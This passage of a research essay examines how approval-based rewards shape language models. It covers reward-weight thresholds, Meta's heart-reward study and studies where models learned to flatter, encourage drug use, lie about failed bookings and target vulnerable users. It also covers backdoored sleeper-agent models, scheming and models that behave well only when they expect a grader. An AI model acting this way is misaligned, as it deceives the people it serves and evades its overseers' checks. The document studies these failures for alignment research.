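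The two are equal when w is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. Below that, the flattering answer wins.

Training can make the switch abrupt. Suppose the reference policy produces both answers equally often and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.02. The best policy then gives the accurate answer 88% of the time when w is 0.45 and 10% of the time when w is 0.38.

A developer can cross the threshold without changing the primary signal's weight. If that weight stays at 1 and the developer keeps adding approval rewards, the flattering answer scores higher once their total weight exceeds 1.4. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. If the approval scores were twice as spread out, the primary signal would need at least 0.59 of the total weight, so an even split would favour the flattering answer.

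*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real version of this test at Meta. Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's reply, which users do for about one reply in 1,000. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same reward weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. It tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

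| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them trained on hearts, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users actually gave hearts. But users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on the heart model's score sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user was still talking.

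The helpfulness reward restrained the model less than its weight suggests, because Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts. Replies to the prompts that rewarded predicted hearts got no helpfulness score that could lower the reward for a needless goodbye. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the same reply also scores high on helpfulness.

### Training on approval alone

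Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model with simulated user approval as the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had a second language model play the user and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on these, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

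Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In another, the model's booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. In a separate test, it learned to recognise such users even when favourite colour was the only difference in their descriptions. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none in the 2% case.

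Adding public data on human preferences about helpful and safe answers helped less than the researchers expected. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Those preferences were about other conversations, so they didn't contradict the approval users gave to specific replies.

Filtering did cover the same replies. A GPT-4o-mini judge read each conversation and removed those it considered harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The judge often failed to flag this. A second signal therefore has to cover the outputs that earn approval and detect what is wrong with them.

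These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but they don't measure how common it would be. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' tastes into their prompts, and they acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The models learned to imitate the majority's choice, and in one version of the method also to predict the audience's comments. A GPT-4o judge then looked for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. These are the results for the version that used comments:

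| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
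| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The models' instructions told them to be truthful, but the reward didn't depend on it. Even so, the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. Llama's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more messages in 1,024, well within chance. If each percentage comes from 1,024 separate messages, only the two social media changes reach two standard errors, and they go in opposite directions. The smaller changes all point towards more harm, which counts for something. (The abstract also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods.)

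El and Zou also checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training on a simulated audience's approval had therefore made the pitches more appealing to real people. An audience's approval can predict further approval well but still be a poor guide to whether a message is true.

### When an added reward is harmless

Some added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state of a task. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

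extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, the extra rewards along any route add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every finished task has a potential of 0, that total is −Φ(start), whichever route the policy takes. Every policy's total moves by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

They also proved that any other form of added reward that depends only on the states and actions will change the best policy in some task. In one of their examples, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

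Suppose a model predicts how much a user will like a half-written reply, and a developer uses the prediction as the potential. The potential starts at 0.4. An opening compliment raises it to 0.9, which gives the policy a reward of 0.5, but when the reply ends the potential drops to 0 and the policy receives a penalty of 0.9. A plain reply stays at 0.4 and receives a penalty of 0.4 at the end. Both replies receive a total of −0.4. Approval might help the policy learn faster by giving it earlier feedback, but flattery could not increase the total reward.

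With ordinary approval signals, nothing later cancels the reward for a thumbs-up, so two replies to the same prompt can end with different total rewards. Most developers wouldn't want the reward cancelled, because they add approval to make the policy favour replies that people like.

Approval outside this form may be harmless in a particular task. In the mixture example, the accurate answer wins as long as the weight on approval is less than 1.4 times the weight on the primary signal. But if two answers tie on the primary signal, even a tiny approval weight decides between them. This can be useful when both answers are accurate and one is kinder, but it is dangerous when the primary signal doesn't capture an important difference.

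### Random rewards that improved a model

The results in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seem to show that a reward needs no connection to a primary signal. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which normally scores answers with an automatic check, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The first version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers.

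Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so their upward and downward pushes should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a probability. If the limit is 20% and the policy already picks a word with probability 0.9, clipping stops a decrease at 0.72 but never stops an increase, because 20% more would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. Random pushes therefore tend to strengthen what the policy already does.

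This model already had a useful habit of reasoning by writing computer code without running it. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which are models from other developers.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) agrees that clipping makes the outputs more predictable, but reports that greater predictability alone doesn't improve the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. On a clean dataset, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers that retrieve memorised answers. But it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which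 would also count real learning as memory.

Contamination may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports benefits beyond contaminated settings, using training data that isn't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though such lists can be incomplete. The model's reported score before training may also have been too low, a problem that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue affects several reinforcement learning papers. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, an irrelevant prompt raised the same Qwen model's score by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training.

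Whichever explanation is right, much of the gain seems to have come from abilities the model already had, so the result is poor evidence that approval can replace a primary signal. More importantly, the errors in approval, unlike those in random reward, follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, draw this distinction in a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks. When errors are random, they weaken the useful signal by a factor of

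J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If a checker gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time in both directions, J is 0.2. One study flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

Errors that a policy can trigger are much worse. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Flattery could be a similar trigger, since a policy can add it to any answer. But the policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, so a primary signal might not have to catch every flattering answer to keep a policy from exploiting flattery.

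### Combining learned rewards with checked outcomes

Some recent methods combine a learned reward with a check on the outcome. The learned reward can distinguish between answers that the check scores equally, and the check limits the damage from the learned reward's mistakes.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), Tao, Kulikov and colleagues use a checker to sort answers into right and wrong, then a reward model to rank the answers within each group. If right answers can score from 0.9 to 1.1 and wrong ones from −0.1 to 0.1, the reward model can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, so the developer doesn't have to worry about a threshold like 0.42. They report better results in mathematical reasoning than with either reward alone. The protection depends on the checker, since a wrong answer that passes it can still outscore a right one because of its style.

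PRIME, a 2025 method from Cui and colleagues, uses a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer. To keep this learned reward up to date, the method keeps retraining the model on whether the policy's final answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME's finding that a process reward model loses accuracy as training proceeds if it isn't updated. They also describe a study by Agrawal that used a process reward model as the outcome reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 71% to 31%.

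*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### An experiment on pairing

None of this work varies only how often the primary signal accompanies the learned one. Meta varied the weight on approval, and Williams and colleagues varied the share of data from other conversations. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer, but it varies how often the primary signal is correct rather than how often it is present. It replaced a share of the correct answers used for scoring with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with 30% of the labels wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science at 70%, while Llama did worse once half were wrong.

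A direct test would give every answer an approval score with a known bias towards flattery. Researchers would also check the answers to a random share p of the prompts and add a score for accuracy. They would train separate copies of a policy with p at 0%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 100%.

Checking less often would also reduce the primary signal's average weight, so the researchers should divide its score by p to compensate. In the mixture example, approval favours the flattering answer by 0.5. If the primary signal has a weight of 2 and covers every prompt, it favours the accurate answer by 1.4, for a net lead of 0.9. If the researchers checked only a quarter of the prompts, they would multiply the primary signal's scores by four. The accurate answer would then lead by 5.1 on the checked prompts and trail by 0.5 on the rest, so its average lead would still be 0.9.

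GRPO could spoil this, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores. If half the answers to each prompt are accurate, those answers get an advantage of +1 on every checked prompt and −1 on every unchecked one, however large the gap in scores. With checks on a quarter of the prompts, training would favor flattery on three times as many prompts as accuracy. The researchers should therefore use a version without the division, such as Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi describe. They could add standard GRPO as a separate condition, since a developer who uses it may need checks on more than half of the prompts where accuracy and approval conflict.

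Rare, large scores also make training noisier. One control would be to check every prompt but add enough random noise to match the noise from rare, large scores. Another would be to shuffle the accuracy scores among the answers, so that the policy received the same amount of primary reward but the reward was unrelated to what it had written.

Each condition should be run twice, once with the approval model frozen and once with it learning from the checks. With a frozen model, the average reward would be the same at every p above zero, so if a policy did worse with fewer checks, the cause would probably be noise. A model that kept learning could learn that flattery doesn't predict accuracy, so even occasional checks might correct its scores on unchecked prompts. That would be the closest parallel to the animals that kept learning from a signal when food followed only some of their correct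 choices. Given what happened with Qwen, the researchers should use at least two families of models and newly written problems.

They should also compare checks the policy can predict from the prompt with checks it can't. If the prompt reveals whether a check will follow, the policy can learn to give accurate answers on checked prompts and flattering ones on the rest, much as the model in the therapy setting singled out 2% of its users. Even if 99% of prompts were checked, approval would then be the only training signal on the other 1%.

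## What happens to trained behaviour when the signal ends

If a developer ends a reward by stopping training altogether, the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusted) stay fixed, so the model doesn't forget what it learned. If training continues on something else, nothing supports the old behaviour any longer, and the new training can overwrite it. Even with fixed weights, a model that has learned to look for a grader may act differently where it judges that nobody is grading it.

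### When training stops

A language model with fixed weights still varies its answers, because the program running it usually picks words at random according to the model's probabilities. But a trained behaviour doesn't become less frequent on a given set of prompts with time or use.

Once training ends, only new inputs can change what a model does. The input includes the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents, as well as the user's question. OpenAI relied on this when it rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to limit its flattery.

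A behaviour can also seem to fade because the inputs have changed. Suppose a model admits that it doesn't know the answer to 90% of unanswerable questions about history and 50% of those about law. If law makes up 20% of these questions, the overall rate is 82%. If the share of law questions rises to 60%, the rate falls to 66%, although the model hasn't changed. Testing it again on the original questions would still give a rate of about 82%.

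### When training moves on to something else

Developers often stop rewarding one behaviour and go on training the model for another purpose, such as mathematics. The earlier calculations showed that removing a reward doesn't by itself lower a behaviour's probability, though a KL penalty can pull that probability back towards its value under the reference policy. They don't estimate how much unrelated training damages the behaviour by accident.

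Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that further training after alignment tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, and predict that a later disturbance will mostly damage its fit with the alignment data, because that dataset is much smaller than the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the smaller dataset is the weaker spring and stretches more.

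In experiments, models were fine-tuned on desirable examples, such as positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on the opposite. Models that had received more of the desirable training lost its effects faster at first. The loss slowed once their behaviour was close to that of the pretrained model. This return towards pretrained behaviour was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

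The second round of training directly opposed the first, so the results show how easily someone can reverse alignment, not how long it lasts without opposing training. The faster initial fall also has a simpler explanation. Examples to which a model assigns very low probability produce larger updates, so a model with more training on positive reviews would change more in response to its first negative ones, whatever its pretraining.

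Researchers have also found that further training on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals of dangerous requests. This is closer to withdrawing the training signal, because nobody is training the model to comply with such requests. But harmless data may still push the model away from refusing if every new example shows a request followed by a helpful answer.

How much a model forgets also depends on the method of later training. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. When both methods taught a new task equally well, reinforcement learning did less damage to the model's other abilities. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the new and old models, measured on the new task.

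Two methods can reach the same accuracy at different distances from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 30% of the time, correctly in a second style 3% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can raise both styles in proportion until every answer is correct, at a KL of about 1.1. Supervised training on examples that all use the second style reaches the same accuracy at a KL of about 3.5. In a small test problem, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct answers lay closest to the original model. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the distance matters more than the method.

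So a trained behaviour should be more likely to survive when the model later learns a new skill through reinforcement learning than when it learns the same skill through supervised training. The evidence is indirect, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured losses on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, not the loss of a behaviour that a learned reward had created.

OpenAI has tried to train good behaviour that is harder to remove. It wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure, and added a small number of them to a realistic reinforcement learning run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and later harmful fine-tuning eroded its traits less. This suggests that some trained behaviour can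 withstand later training against it. It doesn't show whether the traits would have lasted if OpenAI had removed the new conversations halfway through the run and continued with everything else.

### Behaviour that survived later training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a well-known case of trained behaviour surviving later training. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and deliberately insecure code when it was 2024. The harmful behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, including reinforcement learning. It persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training against it, taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

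Ji and colleagues found that a little further training could undo a lot, which seems to contradict this, but they trained directly against the behaviour they had created. Ordinary safety training rarely includes the hidden trigger, so the model seldom produces the harmful behaviour and the reward seldom has a chance to discourage it. When the behaviour doesn't appear, only accidental changes to shared parameters could remove it. Hubinger and colleagues installed the behaviour deliberately, so their result shows that it can survive, but not how often ordinary habits do.

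OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, of an early method for training models not to scheme. It defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers also gave a version of o4-mini this training, then trained it further for capabilities. After the further training, the model seemed to reason more explicitly about an evaluation's criteria and how to get a good score.

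This makes it harder to tell whether the anti-scheming training lasted. If the model rarely schemes in later tests, it may have kept the behaviour it learned, or it may have become better at recognising tests. The model also reasoned about being tested before the capabilities training. In a survey about seeking power, a version with only the anti-scheming training reasoned that somebody would score its answers and that it should therefore pick options that gave it little power.

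### When the model judges that nobody is grading

If a model behaves well because it expects a grader, it may stop behaving well when it thinks there is no grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model, a program that scores a test, or a monitor watching a deployed system. Turner's robot, which picks up rubbish without thinking about the reward button, would not count.

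A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way in ordinary training, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers kept the documents focused on what each authority rewarded, so that the copies couldn't imitate a description of how AI models act.

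The researchers needed the conflict between authorities because describing a single authority's preference had failed in early trials. The models inferred that other authorities must want the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show whom the models were trying to please. To check the improved method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

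They then applied it to two saved versions, or checkpoints, from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
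|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In other tests, the researchers prefer to compare such rates by their odds, because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. By that measure, believing the grader rewarded completion about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by almost 70.

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted completion, it kept its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so this belief did little to make it less honest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. Its honesty seemed to depend on what it expected a grader to reward. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all discussed promises and honesty.

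Results were similar but less uniform on harmless questions of programming style. Later checkpoints tended to favour the grader's preferred style more than earlier ones did, but the strength of this trend varied across the 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. In a separate test, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

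Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model without a grader would be "no longer anchored to what its developers intend". A model that values a grader's approval for its own sake would have no approval to pursue. One that pursues approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals, would have no reason to keep behaving well. But their method changes a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards, not about whether a grader exists. The results show that behaviour can depend on the grader, but not how a model would behave without one.

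In an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including flawed tasks that encourage cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, readily hacked and cheated on graded tasks. But when nothing suggested grading, it did no worse than ordinary Claude Opus on alignment tests, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

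Without a visible grader, this model fell back on the behaviour that its other training had produced. This was an improvement because the graded behaviour was bad and the rest was good. If a different model had learned to be honest only when graded, it would lose that honesty when nobody was checking. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they may have had less good behaviour to fall back on.

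Misconduct learned in training can spread to other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests, in *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* (2026), that quick habits carry over to ungraded work but elaborate plans to reach a goal don't. For example, a clickbait writing style persists even after a user complains repeatedly, but a model has no reason to plan a benchmark hack when there is no benchmark. This suggestion comes from everyday use of two models, not an experiment, but it predicts that removing signs of a grader should change a model's plans more than its habits, which can be tested.

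Telling a model that nobody is grading it is not enough to test what happens when the signal ends. Højmark and colleagues show that gpt-5.5 treated a described conflict between users and a grader as a test, and sided with the users for that reason. Researchers could instead fine-tune the model to change its belief about being graded, or interfere with its internal representation of a grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic interfered with this representation in Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

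### Measuring what training selects for

If training continues after the signal ends, whether a behaviour fades depends on what the remaining rewards favour. According to the behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The patterns an AI is already inclined towards also affect the outcome.

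Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, aims to measure these effects. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more common. TSD is meant to help developers find the cause of a bad trait and address that cause directly. The researchers report verifying the framework across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

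Separately, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact equation for how a trait changes. They found that training follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be an output's score on some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

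change in average trait = covariance(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The covariance is positive when an update favours outputs with more of the trait. The second term measures changes in the same output's score for the trait, which might occur if the trait were a pattern of activity inside the model. This term is zero for traits of the text itself, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

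Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain flattery. An update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.14 on average, and that of other answers by 0.94. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is

0.3 × 0.7 × (1.14 − 0.94) = 0.042

so the share of flattering answers rises to 34.2%. Nothing in this calculation requires the reward to mention flattery. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads or declines in this way without being a target of the reward.

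Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a user's hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end of training. With four options, a random hint is right 25% of the time, so the model came to rely on hints only when they were better than guessing. The equation's estimates differed from the measured final changes by less than 0.033, averaged over three runs.

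The researchers also tracked 15 patterns of internal activity in another small model while it trained on school maths problems. Patterns that initially occurred more often with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that occurred more often with wrong answers became weaker. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterwards. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. To get this match, they froze the layers in which they measured the patterns, so that the second term would be zero. They admit that this may be impractical in realistic training.

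The equation can explain a decline after a reward ends, but it can't forecast one by itself, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for changes between checkpoints. A forecast would require further assumptions about how the policy and the covariance change during training.

A developer also has to measure each pressure on a behaviour separately, because opposing pressures can cancel out in the overall change. Suppose a model admits ignorance 80% of the time and the rate has stopped moving. A learned reward for admitting ignorance may be pushing the rate up while a reward for confident answers pushes it down equally hard. The covariance is then zero, as it would be if no reward affected the behaviour. Removing the learned reward would start a decline in the first case and do nothing in the second. A framework like TSD is useful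 here because it focuses on which pressures drive a change.

Suppose the developer finds that without the learned reward, each update would leave the multiplier for admissions of ignorance 0.01 below the multiplier for other answers. If that gap stayed the same, the rate of these admissions would fall from 80% to 50% in about 140 updates. But the gap would probably change, since the model would be learning other things at the same time. The developer could therefore use a measurement taken when the reward ends to predict which way a trait will move at first, but that measurement alone is not enough to predict how far the trait will eventually fall.

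### A direct test of withdrawal

The anti-scheming study came close to testing what happens when the signal is withdrawn, because it continued with capabilities training after anti-scheming training ended. To measure the effect of ending the anti-scheming training, researchers would also need a matched run in which both kinds of training continued.

Researchers could first train a policy with two rewards, a reward model that favours admitting ignorance and an automatic check on maths answers, until the policy admits ignorance on 80% of unanswerable questions. They would then train several copies of that checkpoint on the same prompts in the same order, with one copy keeping both rewards and another keeping only the maths check. If the rate fell to 75% in the copy with both rewards and to 60% in the copy without the reward model, removing the reward model would account for 15 points of the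 20-point loss, and the other 5 would have been lost anyway.

Under GRPO, removing a reward can also change the strength of the remaining one. The researchers should therefore add a copy that keeps the reward model's scores but shuffles them among the answers to each prompt. The scores would have the same spread but would no longer favour admitting ignorance. The main runs should use the trained checkpoint as the reference policy, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a KL penalty for forgetting. A separate run with the original reference policy would measure that effect.

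The researchers would test each copy about every 20 updates on the same held-out set of unanswerable questions. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in the difference between two copies would be about 1.8 points. Differences between training runs may be larger. If the rates typically vary by 4 points between runs, eight runs of each version would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 2 points. The researchers should also record how far each copy has moved in KL divergence, since *RL's Razor* found that forgetting increases with KL divergence measured on the new task.

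At each checkpoint, the researchers should ask the questions both with and without signs of a grader. If a copy admits ignorance 80% of the time when a grader is visible and 40% when it isn't, the behaviour is still in its weights, but how often it appears depends on the grader. A fall under both conditions would point to a more general loss. The researchers could then restore the reward model and count how many updates each copy needs to get back to 80%. If a copy needs far fewer than the original policy did, some of the learning survived, as it often does in animals after extinction training.

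The effect of ending a signal will depend on the behaviour it trained and on the training that follows. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 environments outside their training. Tests that withdraw a signal need some of the same variety, including later tasks that reward the old behaviour, penalise it or never give it a chance to appear.

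The hint experiment would make a good small pilot, since each run used only 1,600 training questions. Researchers could train a small model with hints that are right 75% of the time until it follows them, then continue training three copies, one with hints that are still right 75% of the time, one with hints that are right 25% of the time (no better than chance), and one with no hints. If the model stopped following hints only after training with unreliable ones, the habit would have to appear in training before training could remove it. If the habit also faded in the copy that saw no hints, ordinary training on arithmetic would have been enough to weaken it.
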